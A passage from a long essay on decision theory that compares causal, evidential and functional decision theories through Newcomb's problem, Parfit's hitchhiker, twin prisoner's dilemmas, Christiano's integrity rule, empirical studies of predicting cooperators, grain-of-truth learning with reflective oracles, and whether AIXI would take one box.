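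Spohn distinguishes an agent's act from her decision, by which he means the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention. Ordinary decision graphs omit the decision. He calls a graph that includes it "reflexive" because the agent represents her own decision situation in her model.

In Spohn's version of Kavka's toxin puzzle, a woman gets $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that she intends to drink a toxin the next day, which would make her sick for a few hours. If she decides at noon the next day, after the scan, her decision affects only whether she drinks, so she should decide not to. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scan's result and the drinking, so she should decide to drink. Spohn counts her as decided only if she also intends not to reconsider. Newcomb's problem has the same causal graph if the agent decides before the prediction. Her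 decision then causes both the prediction and her taking one box, and all the arrows run forward in time.

Spohn also explains how a graph without the decision node can have an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. If we delete a common cause from a graph, here the decision, its two effects are still correlated, so we have to join them with an arrow. Normally the arrow would run from the earlier event to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. But a causal agent deletes all arrows into her own act before she chooses, so she would lose the information that her decision influenced the prediction. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction and calls it a "shadow arrow", because it records a common cause, not an influence on the past.

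Spohn regards this as causal decision theory because he still ignores most correlations. If a gene causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, he thinks someone with that desire should smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would neither smoke nor want to. A correlation matters to Spohn's agent only when her own decision is the common cause. In 1982 the philosopher Ellery Eells traced both the prediction and the decision to an earlier cause. Spohn agrees that the agent should take both boxes on Eells's graph, because she already knows what decision situation she is in, and the earlier cause then has no further bearing on her act.

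Spohn extended the reflexive approach to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in his work on dependency equilibria. But the game between copies is harder for him than Newcomb's problem. If someone made the copies before either began to deliberate, their common cause is the template, much as in Eells's graph. The agent's decision could be the common cause only if it were already present in the template.

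Spohn sees a related weakness in his account of Newcomb's problem. Someone may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. He suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as people who have never wondered whether polar bears live in Africa already have a settled view on it. He admits this sounds strange. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion. Neal's objection seems right for anyone whose deliberation could still go either way. For such a person, the decision that matters comes after the prediction, so by Spohn's own reasoning about late decisions, she should take both boxes.

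Neal, a statistician, gives another reason for a causal agent to take one box. He argues that nearly perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she thinks the two are equally likely and cares about what the real person receives, then taking one box has a 50 per cent chance of causing the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. That chance is worth far more to her than the $1,000 she may give up.

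Here a better world model changes which choice is best under CDT, and the causal link it adds is an ordinary one. This change does not help with cruder methods of prediction. When predictors rely on statistical patterns in people's choices, Neal recommends taking both boxes.

### Setting the act or setting the rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the choice of node explicit. It gives each ordinary variable a second variable for its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, such as "take one box if I can see that the other is full". In Newcomb's problem, the agent's rule influences both her act and how the predictor makes the prediction.

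The theories differ in what each has the agent do to this graph. A follower of EDT conditions on her act, which is evidence about her rule and so about the prediction. A follower of CDT sets her act, which cuts its link to the rule, so she learns nothing about the prediction. A follower of FDT sets the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction.

FDT is also updateless, and it uses a logical graph rather than a physical one, so the agent's copies depend on her decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues separate these features and get six theories.

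| Theory | Operation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on act and observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Set act, given observations | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Set act in a logical graph, given observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
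| Updateless CDT | Set rule in a physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Set rule in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT is the most useful entry for the 2014 dispute. Its followers take one box even when both boxes are transparent, and they would also pay the driver, since the hitchhiker case has the same structure. They do this with a graph in which every arrow is physical. Soares's claim that the right graph contains non-causal connections therefore holds for the twins, but an agent can pay the driver without any such connection. She only needs to choose a rule for how to act and stop treating her rescue as given.

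The hitchhiker case also shows why adding an arrow from the act to the prediction is not a general solution. The driver's prediction determines whether the traveller ever reaches the cash machine, so an arrow from his payment to her prediction would create a loop. MacDermott and colleagues find the same problem with transparent boxes. Someone who takes one box only when she sees that the million is missing would falsify any prediction of her act that she can see. A predictor can still correctly predict her rule, including what she would do if she saw a full box.

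An arrow in a causal model can represent a physical influence and still start from something the agent can no longer change. The traveller's rule influenced the driver while the traveller was in the desert. To treat the rule as something he chooses at the cash machine, he has to suppose that it was different an hour ago. If a randomised trial assigns travellers to pay or refuse after they reach town, those who pay end up $1,000 poorer than those who refuse. If a second trial instead trains travellers at random to pay or refuse before they set out, those trained to pay do far better on average. Both trials measure ordinary causal effects, but only the first measures the effect of something the traveller can still do in town.

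Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, intervenes further back, on the decision theory that a whole population follows. In his causal graph, the agent's act doesn't affect the prediction, but her theory does, since it might show in her eye movements or brain activity. With boxes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, a population following CDT does better than one following EDT only if the switch to CDT raises the chance of a two-box prediction by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, the switch doesn't change the prediction, and CDT does better by $1,000. A policymaker can use this comparison to decide which theory to teach, but it doesn't settle whether someone already facing the boxes may suppose that she had been taught another.

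No physical trial on the twins gives the answer that FDT needs, because retraining one copy after the copying leaves the other unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute for FDT, since it needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in disputed cases such as the gum problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies agents that model themselves as part of the world, also uses an evidential theory, partly because today's foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow causal interventions.

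### What depends on the word "causal"

Soares and the reader disagree partly about what CDT includes. The formula for expected utility uses the probability of each outcome given do(a), but does not specify how to find that probability. The reader identified CDT with the formula and left it to the agent's world model to draw the causal graph, while Soares counted drawing the graph as part of the decision procedure. Suppose two programmers build agents that cooperate with their copies, one by changing the code that models the world and the other by changing the code that compares options. If the agents always make the same choices, it matters little which one we call a CDT agent.

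*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) includes in each decision problem a list of "dependants", such as copies and predictors, and a function that gives each one's policy for any policy the agent might adopt. A perfect copy has the same policy as the agent. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow makes a similar distinction between the model and the decision rule for agents who know in advance how their choices will turn out. He argues that some supposed problems for CDT are really problems for our theories of counterfactuals.

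Soares has the better case for how to use the word "cause". An arrow in one of Pearl's graphs represents a claim that an intervention could test. Forcing the agent to choose differently would not change her copy's choice, so the arrow between them is false. If defenders of CDT may add such arrows whenever the theory gives bad advice, no case could count against it. This resembles the trick of altering an agent's values to get the desired answer.

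The substantive question is which facts an agent may treat as depending on her choice. Reputation does not raise this question, because an act's effects on reputation come after the act and belong in any adequate causal graph. If someone else gave an unhappy customer a refund in the merchant's name, the customer would still think better of the merchant and come back. By contrast, forcing an agent to act differently would change neither her copy's choice nor a prediction already made, so she has to decide whether to hold these fixed.

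Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, would hold fixed everything that the agent's decision does not causally affect. The agent may then suppose that if she decided differently, Ekman would see a different expression on her face, but not that her copy would choose differently. Spohn could accept the same principle while placing her decision earlier. Soares would let anything that depends on her decision procedure vary. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, he distinguishes himself from his own decision procedure. The whole person, who can feel the wind on his face, has not existed before, but a predictor may already have run the procedure he applies to a simple choice between boxes, and that procedure controls what follows from each run.

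These views recommend different acts when Ekman reads the agent's old writings. The reader's reasoning implies that she should take both boxes, because nothing she thinks now can change what she wrote. Under FDT, her choice depends on how Ekman used the writings. Suppose he used them to work out how she reasons, then predicted her choice by following that reasoning, and this makes him right 70 per cent of the time. A follower of FDT then values one box at $700,000 and both at $301,000, so she takes only one box and leaves the $1,000.

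## Whether others' judgements of us depend on what we now choose

Soares argued in 2014 that people face crude predictors every day, though few will ever face an expert who has read everything they wrote about decision theory. We form an impression of a stranger almost at once, sometimes before he speaks. We notice brief expressions, posture and a rhythm of speech that he does not control, and these help us decide whether to hire him or share a flat with him. In Soares's view, these signals reveal information about how the stranger will act, and anyone who responds to them puts him in a Newcomblike problem. This holds even if the signals are wrong quite often, as long as they correlate somewhat with his later conduct.

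Soares gave poker as an example, since its players work hard to control signals that most people cannot. Another example was a motorist whose car has broken down on a rainy night and who hopes a farmer will let him in. Soares also included his own meetings at Google, where he pitched projects to half a dozen team leads and adjusted each pitch to how he expected that person to decide. He acknowledged that in many such cases the prediction affects the payoffs too little to matter.

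Soares at first counted a problem as Newcomblike if the leaked information was correlated with the eventual act. A reader objected that this was far too general, because it would also cover a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. For Soares's argument to work, the signals would have to change if the person's disposition changed. Soares agreed and amended the essay to require that someone who was going to act differently would have leaked different information. It is much easier to show that first impressions are often right than to show that they meet this condition.

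### The job interview

Soares's job interview shows what is at stake. The candidate's payoff depends on how she looked when she arrived and how she then behaves.

| | She is bold | She is timid |
|---|---|---|
| **She arrived looking confident** | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **She arrived looking shy** | −$10 | $0 |

Once a causal agent is in the room, she expects $10 × (1 − *p*) less from being bold than from being timid, where *p* is the probability that she looked confident. She is therefore timid. Because she can foresee this, she arrives looking shy and loses $100,000 at the door, while being timid saves her at most $10 in the room.

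The link between demeanour and conduct need not be perfect for bold candidates to do better on average. If a candidate's demeanour matches her later behaviour 60 per cent of the time, bold candidates average $59,996 and timid ones $40,000. Bold candidates have the higher average whenever the match rate exceeds about 50.003 per cent.

If a candidate resolves before an interview to be bold and then looks confident, DiGiovanni regards her confident look as an ordinary effect of the resolution. If she has made no resolution and looks shy, speaking up cannot change how she looked when she arrived. It may still make her feel more confident, which could improve the rest of the interview, but that is also an ordinary effect of her behaviour.

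Soares's story excludes this last possibility by having the first impression decide everything, but real interviewers keep watching. If a candidate who looked shy has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing their minds by being bold, the expected gain outweighs the risk of being laughed at, and she should be bold according to CDT. This small, realistic change to the story makes the theories agree, and Briggs argued in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that such changes often would.

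Another of Soares's readers explained the shy face differently, suggesting that it may show how much a candidate minds being laughed at. Someone who hardly minds looks confident and has no reason to be timid, while someone who dreads it looks shy whatever she decides. Boldness and a confident look would still go together, but a shy candidate could not improve her chances by choosing to be bold; she would have to care less about ridicule. The reader thought the same might be true of trustworthiness, since people who value it both talk and behave differently. A causal agent who wanted others to trust her would then have reason to change her values and keep her decision theory.

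### What a choice reveals to someone who knows herself

A story by a third reader shows how a prediction can be better than guesswork without depending on the choice. A billionaire, Mr Psi, interviews his guests for hours about their lives and opinions. He then offers each guest a transparent box containing $1 and an opaque box, which contains $1,000 if he predicted that the guest would take only the opaque box. He has records of 463 games.

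| | Guest took one box | Guest took both |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque box full** | 40 | 31 |
| **Opaque box empty** | 145 | 247 |

Guests who took one box won $216 on average, and those who took both won $113. A guest who looks through the records discovers that Mr Psi ignores every answer except the one about belief in God. He fills the opaque box for believers and leaves it empty for everyone else. Believers took one box 56 per cent of the time and non-believers 37 per cent, which explains the difference in winnings. An atheist who knows this can be sure that the opaque box is empty. She would win nothing by taking it alone and $1 by taking both.

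Her choice would have been evidence about the box before she learned Mr Psi's method, but it no longer is, because she already knows the fact about herself that he used. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after a version of the smoking case. If a gene causes both cancer and a craving for cigarettes, a smoker who notices the craving (the "tickle") already has that evidence of the gene. Whether she then smokes gives her no further evidence about her genes, so even EDT lets her smoke.

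DiGiovanni applies this to Soares's examples. People who cheat may look less trustworthy on average than people who do not, but someone deciding whether to cheat already knows roughly how trustworthy she is and what she has been thinking. Given that knowledge, cheating is no further evidence that others distrust her. DiGiovanni suggests that the telltale expression comes from seriously considering the antisocial act. If so, a person who thinks hard about cheating and decides against it may look just as shifty as one who goes ahead.

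The defence depends on how well people know themselves. DiGiovanni assumes that the job candidate has enough insight into why she acts, even if it is imperfect, for her choice to give her no further evidence that should affect her decision. This is plausible for a strong craving or obvious nerves. It is less plausible for a slight tension around the eyes that others notice and she does not, because her choice might then be her best clue to what they saw.

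A follower of FDT can accept the tickle defence's whole account of evidence and still disagree with CDT about the interview, because she asks what depends on her way of deciding. The two theories disagree here only if a candidate's demeanour reflects how she will reason. Suppose the candidate looks shy because she has foreseen the reasoning she will use in the room: "They have already formed their view, so I had better not risk being laughed at." Her shy look and her timid behaviour then have the same source, and they remain connected even if she knows this. If she looks shy because of a lifelong dread of ridicule instead, FDT and CDT agree that being timid does her no harm.

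The two sides also differ over poker. DiGiovanni regards a poker face as ordinary causal control over the signals a player sends. Chris Leong replied in the comments that a player can try to look as though he won't fold, but that this is never quite the same as being someone who really won't. Good bluffers narrow the difference, but we would need experiments to find out how much of it remains for most people.

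### Old writings and a watched face

Whether a person can still influence a judgement depends on when it is made. In the two cases from 2014, an agent's present thoughts could influence Ekman's judgement when he watched her face as she pressed a hidden button, but not when he relied on her old writings.

When Ekman is watching, a causal agent can influence him by sincerely deciding to take one box or by pretending to. Suppose he fills the opaque box after reading her face, and reads honest faces correctly 70 per cent of the time. She can expect $700,000 if she sincerely decides to take one box, and $301,000 if she decides to take both and lets it show. If she takes both while trying to look like someone taking one, and this fools Ekman with probability *f*, she can expect $1,000,000*f* + $1,000, which is more than she gets by sincerely taking one box when *f* is above 69.9 per cent. CDT handles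 the case without difficulty, but it recommends honestly taking one box only if she can't fool Ekman that often.

Most everyday judgements fall between these two cases. An employer may form an impression of a candidate in the morning and leave her alone with the petty cash in the afternoon. Any decision she made on the way to work may have shown in her face. But if she first thinks of taking the money after lunch, the thought comes too late to affect his impression. He could have detected only the sort of person she already was, including how she would respond to such a thought.

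### Choosing as if everyone will know

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a rule that ignores these differences in timing. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, he says that he normally picks the act whose consequences he likes best. To act with integrity, he chooses the same way but pretends that choosing an act causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it.

Suppose a friend tells an agent in confidence about a business opportunity worth $500 to him, and he could make another $200 by passing it on. If she had known he would do that, she would not have told him. Although he already has the information, he counts the $500 as a cost of betraying her, so he keeps the secret. A causal agent would count as a cost only what might happen if she found out.

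Christiano knows that his choice does not affect the past. He defends the rule by listing what people actually base their judgements of him on and arguing that each item gives him a reason to act with integrity. A follower of CDT can accept only some of these reasons.

| What others go by | Why integrity helps him | Does today's act cause the benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Their past dealings with him | They will remember this one too | Yes |
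| His reputation | Other people will hear about it | Yes |
| Their dealings with similar people | They will treat those people better, and he cares about them | Yes |
| Their dealings with similar people | Those people probably decide as he does, and he wants them to treat him well | No |
| Reasoning about what he will do | They are imperfectly simulating the reasoning he is now using | No |
| His face, words and manner | Someone who would decide this way comes across as such | No, but his character does |

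Christiano argues that because these factors together account for all of what people think of him, he can replace them with a single imaginary influence of his choice on their opinion and reach nearly the same decision. This argument overlooks two things. People also judge one another by things that no choice affects, such as an accent or a resemblance to someone they dislike, so the factors that respond to his choice don't account for all of their opinion. And today's act can affect only what people remember later, whereas the friend told him her secret because of what she already remembered. This difference matters a great deal in a last meeting, but hardly at all in a long friendship, where she would respond to each betrayal by withholding the next secret.

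Christiano also argues that a low chance of being caught is a weaker reason to behave badly than it seems. Suppose Alice would detect Bob's bad behaviour half the time in one situation and 5 per cent of the time in another. To deter him equally, she has to make the penalty ten times larger in the second. She also detects a tenth as much of his bad behaviour there, so each instance she detects should change her opinion of him almost ten times as much. If being caught costs Bob $200 in the first situation and $2,000 in the second, cheating costs him an expected $100 in both.

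This reasoning is entirely causal, and it strengthens the case that a good world model leads to honesty. But if the chance of discovery is 1 in 1,000, the penalty would have to be $100,000 to keep the expected cost at $100, and Alice's good opinion may not be worth that much to Bob. Christiano accepts that it is a very special case when nobody knows the person and nobody will ever discover the act. He thinks the best policy changes rapidly as circumstances depart from that case.

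Christiano relies partly on his concern for other people to close the small gap that remains. If complete integrity is best for everyone and nearly complete integrity is best for him, he is happy to give up the difference, especially since a simple policy saves him a lot of calculation. A follower of CDT who cared as much about others could do the same. Like Briggs, Christiano thinks really hard decision-theoretic cases are rare, although questions of integrity come up surprisingly often.

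One of Christiano's readers objected that an ideal utilitarian would not need a separate idea of integrity, because she would maximise expected utility, taking into account how her acts affect other people's opinions. Soares had heard nearly the same objection about reputation. Christiano gave the same kind of answer as Soares, citing Parfit's hitchhiker as the standard counterexample.

Hoffman (2017), in *Taking integrity literally*, raises a different objection, that the rule depends on who is judging. Someone hiding Anne Frank's family would not want the Nazis to know what kind of person he is. Christiano had replied that the host need only imagine people learning that he would behave subversively if his views differed drastically from theirs. Hoffman answers that revealing even this is dangerous, since such a regime punishes anyone with independent principles. He concludes that the rule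 gives way whenever a sufficiently violent group demands it. The objection shows that being easy to read, like Gauthier's translucency, is valuable only among people who reward the right things.

Six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the rule, but he was less confident about the whole subject. He had become more hesitant about retaliation, which the original essay had allowed even when retaliating did no direct good.

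### How well people can spot a cooperator

The best-known experiment on how well strangers can predict each other's choices in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993). Its 99 subjects talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing they would play afterwards. Each subject then chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two and predicted their choices. A player received $3 for defecting against a cooperator, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. The subjects' predictions were right 11 percentage points more often than Frank and colleagues expected by chance.

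Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, dispute this measure of chance. Suppose that 75 of 100 players cooperate, and that an observer predicts cooperation for 63 of them and for 15 of the 25 defectors. She is right 73 times. Someone who made the same number of each prediction at random would be right 64 times on average, but someone who predicted cooperation for everybody would be right 75 times. Belot and colleagues conclude that, by this stricter standard, the observers in the 1993 experiment did no better than chance.

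The stricter standard is right for someone who wants to make as many correct predictions as possible, but it is less suited to testing whether dispositions are readable. The observer in the example trusts 84 per cent of cooperators and only 60 per cent of defectors, so being a cooperator improves a player's chance of being trusted. Gauthier's argument and the hitchhiker case depend on this difference.

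The odds ratio measures that difference by comparing the odds that an observer predicts cooperation for a cooperator with the odds that she predicts it for a defector. A ratio of 1 means that her predictions carry no information. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) used it in *We can see inside* to combine the 1993 experiment with two later ones by other researchers and three of their own. In all six, students talked for 10 to 30 minutes, then played the game and predicted each other's choices.

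Their own results varied widely. The first study, with 60 participants in groups of three or four, gave a ratio of 0.90, which is no evidence of accuracy. The second, with 84 participants, gave 2.19. The third, with 158, gave 4.00, but its players learned what their partners had chosen, so it was less like a one-shot interaction. Across all six studies the pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Without the third study it was 1.99.

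A ratio of 2.19 means that an observer who trusts half of all defectors trusts about 69 per cent of cooperators. An observer equally good at recognising both would be right about 60 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough for the hitchhiker to do better by being someone who would pay, but not for Gauthier's argument. With the payoffs Frank and colleagues used, Franssen's version of the condition requires people to be right more than two-thirds of the time, however common constrained maximizers are. Even the top of the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of only about 65 per cent.

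Belot and colleagues studied players with more to gain from deceit. On a Dutch television show, two contestants each made a short speech to the other, then chose whether to share or grab a prize with a median value of €1,683. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that contestant took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. The researchers showed 169 observers recordings from 69 episodes, stopping before the choice, and paid them for accurate estimates of the probability that each contestant would share.

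Contestants shared 43 per cent of the time. The observers correctly guessed this average, but when they judged particular contestants, their estimates of the chance of sharing averaged 52 per cent. These estimates were 7 percentage points higher for contestants who went on to share than for those who grabbed. When Belot and colleagues turned the estimates into yes-or-no predictions, the observers were right 52 per cent of the time. Always predicting "grab" would have been right 57 per cent of the time.

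The speeches contained better clues than the observers realised. Contestants who volunteered a promise to share did share 73 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent of those who made no promise. Yet observers could not tell which volunteered promises were honest. After the speeches, they put the chance of sharing at 56 per cent for contestants who went on to keep such a promise and 53 per cent for those who broke it. If the other contestant had trusted people to the same degree, someone who kept the promise could have expected 28 per cent of the prize and someone who broke it 53 per cent.

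Observers did better when the host unexpectedly asked a contestant whether he would share. Nearly everyone said yes, but only 26 per cent of those who promised kept their word. The observers' estimates rose from 43 to 53 per cent for the honest contestants and fell from 56 to 52 per cent for the liars. Belot and colleagues suggest that surprise makes a lie harder to hide. But only about five contestants kept a promise they made to the host, so the finding may not hold up.

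These results are roughly in line with research on lie detection. Belot and colleagues cite a review by Aldert Vrij, which found that untrained people were correct about 54 per cent of the time and that people such as secret service agents did somewhat better. According to Sparks and colleagues, predictions of cooperation seem less accurate when observers see only a picture or video, or when the players do not know a game is coming.

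### Would a change of mind have shown?

An observer can predict cooperation better than chance for several reasons, and only some of them support Soares's argument. One reason is that she relies on facts the player's choice cannot change, such as gender. On the Dutch show, women were 19 percentage points more likely to share than men, and observers' estimates for them were 8 points higher. Observers' estimates were 7 points higher for contestants who shared than for those who did not, and by a rough calculation gender accounts for one to two of those points. Deciding to share does not change a contestant's gender, so this part of the observers' accuracy resembles Mr Psi's.

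In the student experiments, the observer may also have influenced the player, because each subject was predicting the choice of someone she had just talked to. If two subjects got on well and agreed to cooperate, each could predict the other's choice from that agreement, without detecting a fixed disposition. This is a causal benefit of friendly conversation. The television observers could not influence the people on the recordings, which may be one reason their predictions were less accurate.

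The remaining accuracy probably comes from faces, voices and words that reflect what a person is like or already intends. This accuracy supports Parfit's and Gauthier's assumption that dispositions are visible to some extent. But these studies compare cooperators with non-cooperators, so they do not show what observers would have thought of the same person if she had chosen differently.

An experiment could test more directly whether people detect a fresh decision. Researchers might let pairs of strangers talk and then, during a short break, privately offer some of them a bonus for cooperating. If their partners trusted them more after the conversation resumed, the new decision must have shown in their behaviour. A causal agent could use that finding, because her decision would cause the other person's trust.

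If the researchers offered the bonus only after the partners had written down their predictions, it could change what people did but not what anyone had predicted. The traveller at the cash machine is in the same position, because the driver has already judged him. Suppose an argument for keeping the money first occurs to him in town. When the driver read his face in the desert, he could allow for that argument only if something about the traveller already showed how he would respond to an argument he had not yet thought of. Half an hour's conversation may reveal that about some people, but we can't tell from an average accuracy of 60 per cent which people, or how much it reveals.

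## Whether an agent can learn a good enough model of others like itself

Whether a driver's judgement still depends on what the traveller decides is a fact about the driver, so a defender of CDT can treat it as one more thing to learn. In 2014, another reader of Soares's essay thought that with good enough models, essentially all decision theories would recommend the right act. The reader added that our models often fall short, and that this may be unavoidable when the world contains agents at least as complex as the one modelling them. A weather forecaster can keep improving her model because the weather doesn't respond to her forecasts, but a person she tries to predict may also be predicting her.

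### The regress of mutual prediction

In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins $1 if their choices match, and Bob wins $1 if they differ. Alice's best choice depends on what she expects Bob to do, which depends on what he expects her to do, and so on. If both are programs that simulate their opponent before choosing, Alice's program has to simulate Bob's program simulating hers, and so on, so neither ever finishes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned.

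Game theorists usually end the regress by assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, both would then choose heads half the time. But it isn't obvious why people who don't know each other's strategies would play this way. As Wyeth and colleagues point out, someone whose opponent at rock-paper-scissors usually picks rock may reasonably pick paper instead of choosing at random.

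### Learning from play

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players can learn to play an equilibrium. In their model, the same players repeat a game forever, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each initially assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using, updates them by Bayes' rule, and acts to maximise her expected discounted payoff. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. The players then learn to predict one another, and play comes to resemble a near-equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy.

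A small grain of truth is enough because evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose Bob always repeats the sequence heads, tails, tails. Alice gives this a one-in-a-million chance and otherwise expects him to toss a coin. Each round that fits the sequence doubles the odds in its favour, so after 20 rounds she thinks the two explanations are about equally likely, and after 30 she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that Bob is repeating the sequence. If she had given the sequence zero probability, she would have kept expecting coin tosses forever.

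*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a simple case in which each player gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each thinks the other will cooperate until some round, or forever, but will defect forever once the other player defects. A patient player who expects her partner to stop cooperating in round 50 does best to stop in round 49, which is another strategy of the same kind. So whatever probabilities the players start with, their best replies are always strategies they already consider possible. Eventually they either both cooperate forever or both defect forever.

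This arrangement fails once tit-for-tat is added to the set. After a round of mutual defection, a player who suspects her partner of playing tit-for-tat may do best to try cooperating again. No strategy in the enlarged set does that, so her partner has assigned it zero probability.

The theorem partly supports the defenders of CDT, because it shows that causal agents can learn accurate models of each other just by playing, provided they start with suitable beliefs. But the folk theorem still allows many equilibria, and predicting each other accurately doesn't ensure that the agents reach a good one.

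### Why the condition is hard to meet

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding strategies one at a time to the sets that players consider may never guarantee a grain of truth. Suppose the set Bob considers lacks Alice's best strategy, so we add it. This changes Bob's beliefs and may change his best strategy to one that Alice has not considered. If we add that to her set, her best strategy may change in turn. To guarantee a grain of truth, we need a set that already contains the best replies of players whose beliefs range over that same set.

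The economist John Nachbar proved that for games like matching pennies, no set of strategies can meet four requirements at once. As Wyeth and colleagues state them:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that uses only moves to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.
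- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the set.

Suppose Alice wants to match Bob's move, Bob wants to avoid matching hers, and neither ever randomises. If both learned to predict each other and acted on their predictions, Alice would match Bob every time from then on, and Bob would avoid matching her every time. Both can't happen, so at least one of them has failed to learn or has failed to use what they learned. Nachbar's theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the better move in any single round whatever the other player does.

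Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related difficulty in 2001. A rational player of matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Tiny random changes to the payoffs reduce the probability of an exact tie to zero, so rational players stop randomising. They then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions.

### An oracle that can toss a coin

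Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's condition. They used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that a program can use to check whether some program will output 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The program being checked may also use the oracle, which makes paradoxes possible. For instance, a program could use the oracle to check whether it is itself more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the less likely one according to the oracle, so either definite answer would be false.

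A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly *p*. When the true probability is above or below *p*, it must answer correctly. It gives the contrary program each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and a random answer is allowed. For programs that may run forever without an output, the oracle fills in the missing probability in a consistent way.

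The strategies that a program with access to this oracle could follow include every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out. They also include the best strategies for Bayesian players whose beliefs range over this whole set. For example, a player of matching pennies can ask the oracle whether heads is worth more than tails. If they are worth the same, the oracle answers at random, so her choice is random too.

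This set avoids Nachbar's result because it lacks the deterministic strategies needed to meet his third requirement. It avoids Foster and Young's because it contains only as many strategies as there are programs, which is too few to cover payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's effect on the players' beliefs also makes heads and tails worth exactly the same.

Leike and colleagues said that Bayesian players in this set would approach an equilibrium if they knew what game they were playing and knew that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later found that the earlier paper had not fully proved this. They proved it and showed that the players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian.

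Players who don't know the game may never learn to play well, even with a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, Alice repeats heads, heads, tails, while Bob always plays heads. Alice wins two of every three rounds and Bob wins the other. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but each starts out almost certain that changing their routine would mean never winning again, so they don't experiment and never discover that this is false. The players approach an equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to her current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again.

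No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers exactly. Leike and colleagues proved that for at least one such oracle, a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though nobody can tell when they have. Wyeth and colleagues think this makes the theory at least distantly plausible as a model of people, whose limited computing power forces them to stop reasoning about each other at some point. They find it harder to justify the assumption that all the players consult the same oracle. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

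So a causal agent can in principle have accurate beliefs about other agents as capable as she is. But the players in these theorems treat each other's strategies as independent of their own, so she still defects against a copy of herself in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### Would a perfect learner take one box?

In the comments on Soares's 2014 essay, readers argued about whether an ideal learner such as AIXI would do better in Newcomb's problem. AIXI is a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and no computer could run it. It considers every program that could be producing its observations. A program's initial weight halves with each extra bit of length, so AIXI favours simple explanations. It discards programs that don't fit what it has seen and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the rest.

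One commenter expected AIXI to take both boxes. Each program in its model receives AIXI's actions as input and returns what AIXI will observe. In some programs the opaque box is already full or already empty, and in others its contents depend on AIXI's action. Ordinary experience of the physical world favours programs with fixed contents, because money does not appear in closed boxes when someone reaches for them. In every such program, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so she leaves the opaque box empty. The commenter thought AIXI made the same mistake as CDT, because it cannot represent the prediction and its own action as results of the same formula.

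Another commenter thought AIXI would take one box. Newcomb's problem requires the agent to have good evidence that the predictor is reliable. If AIXI has that evidence, most of the weight must be on programs in which the box's contents match its choice. Such a program need not be much longer than the others. It could include a prediction and an instruction to run forever if AIXI's next action does not match it. The extra length is fixed, so a fixed amount of evidence would make up for it.

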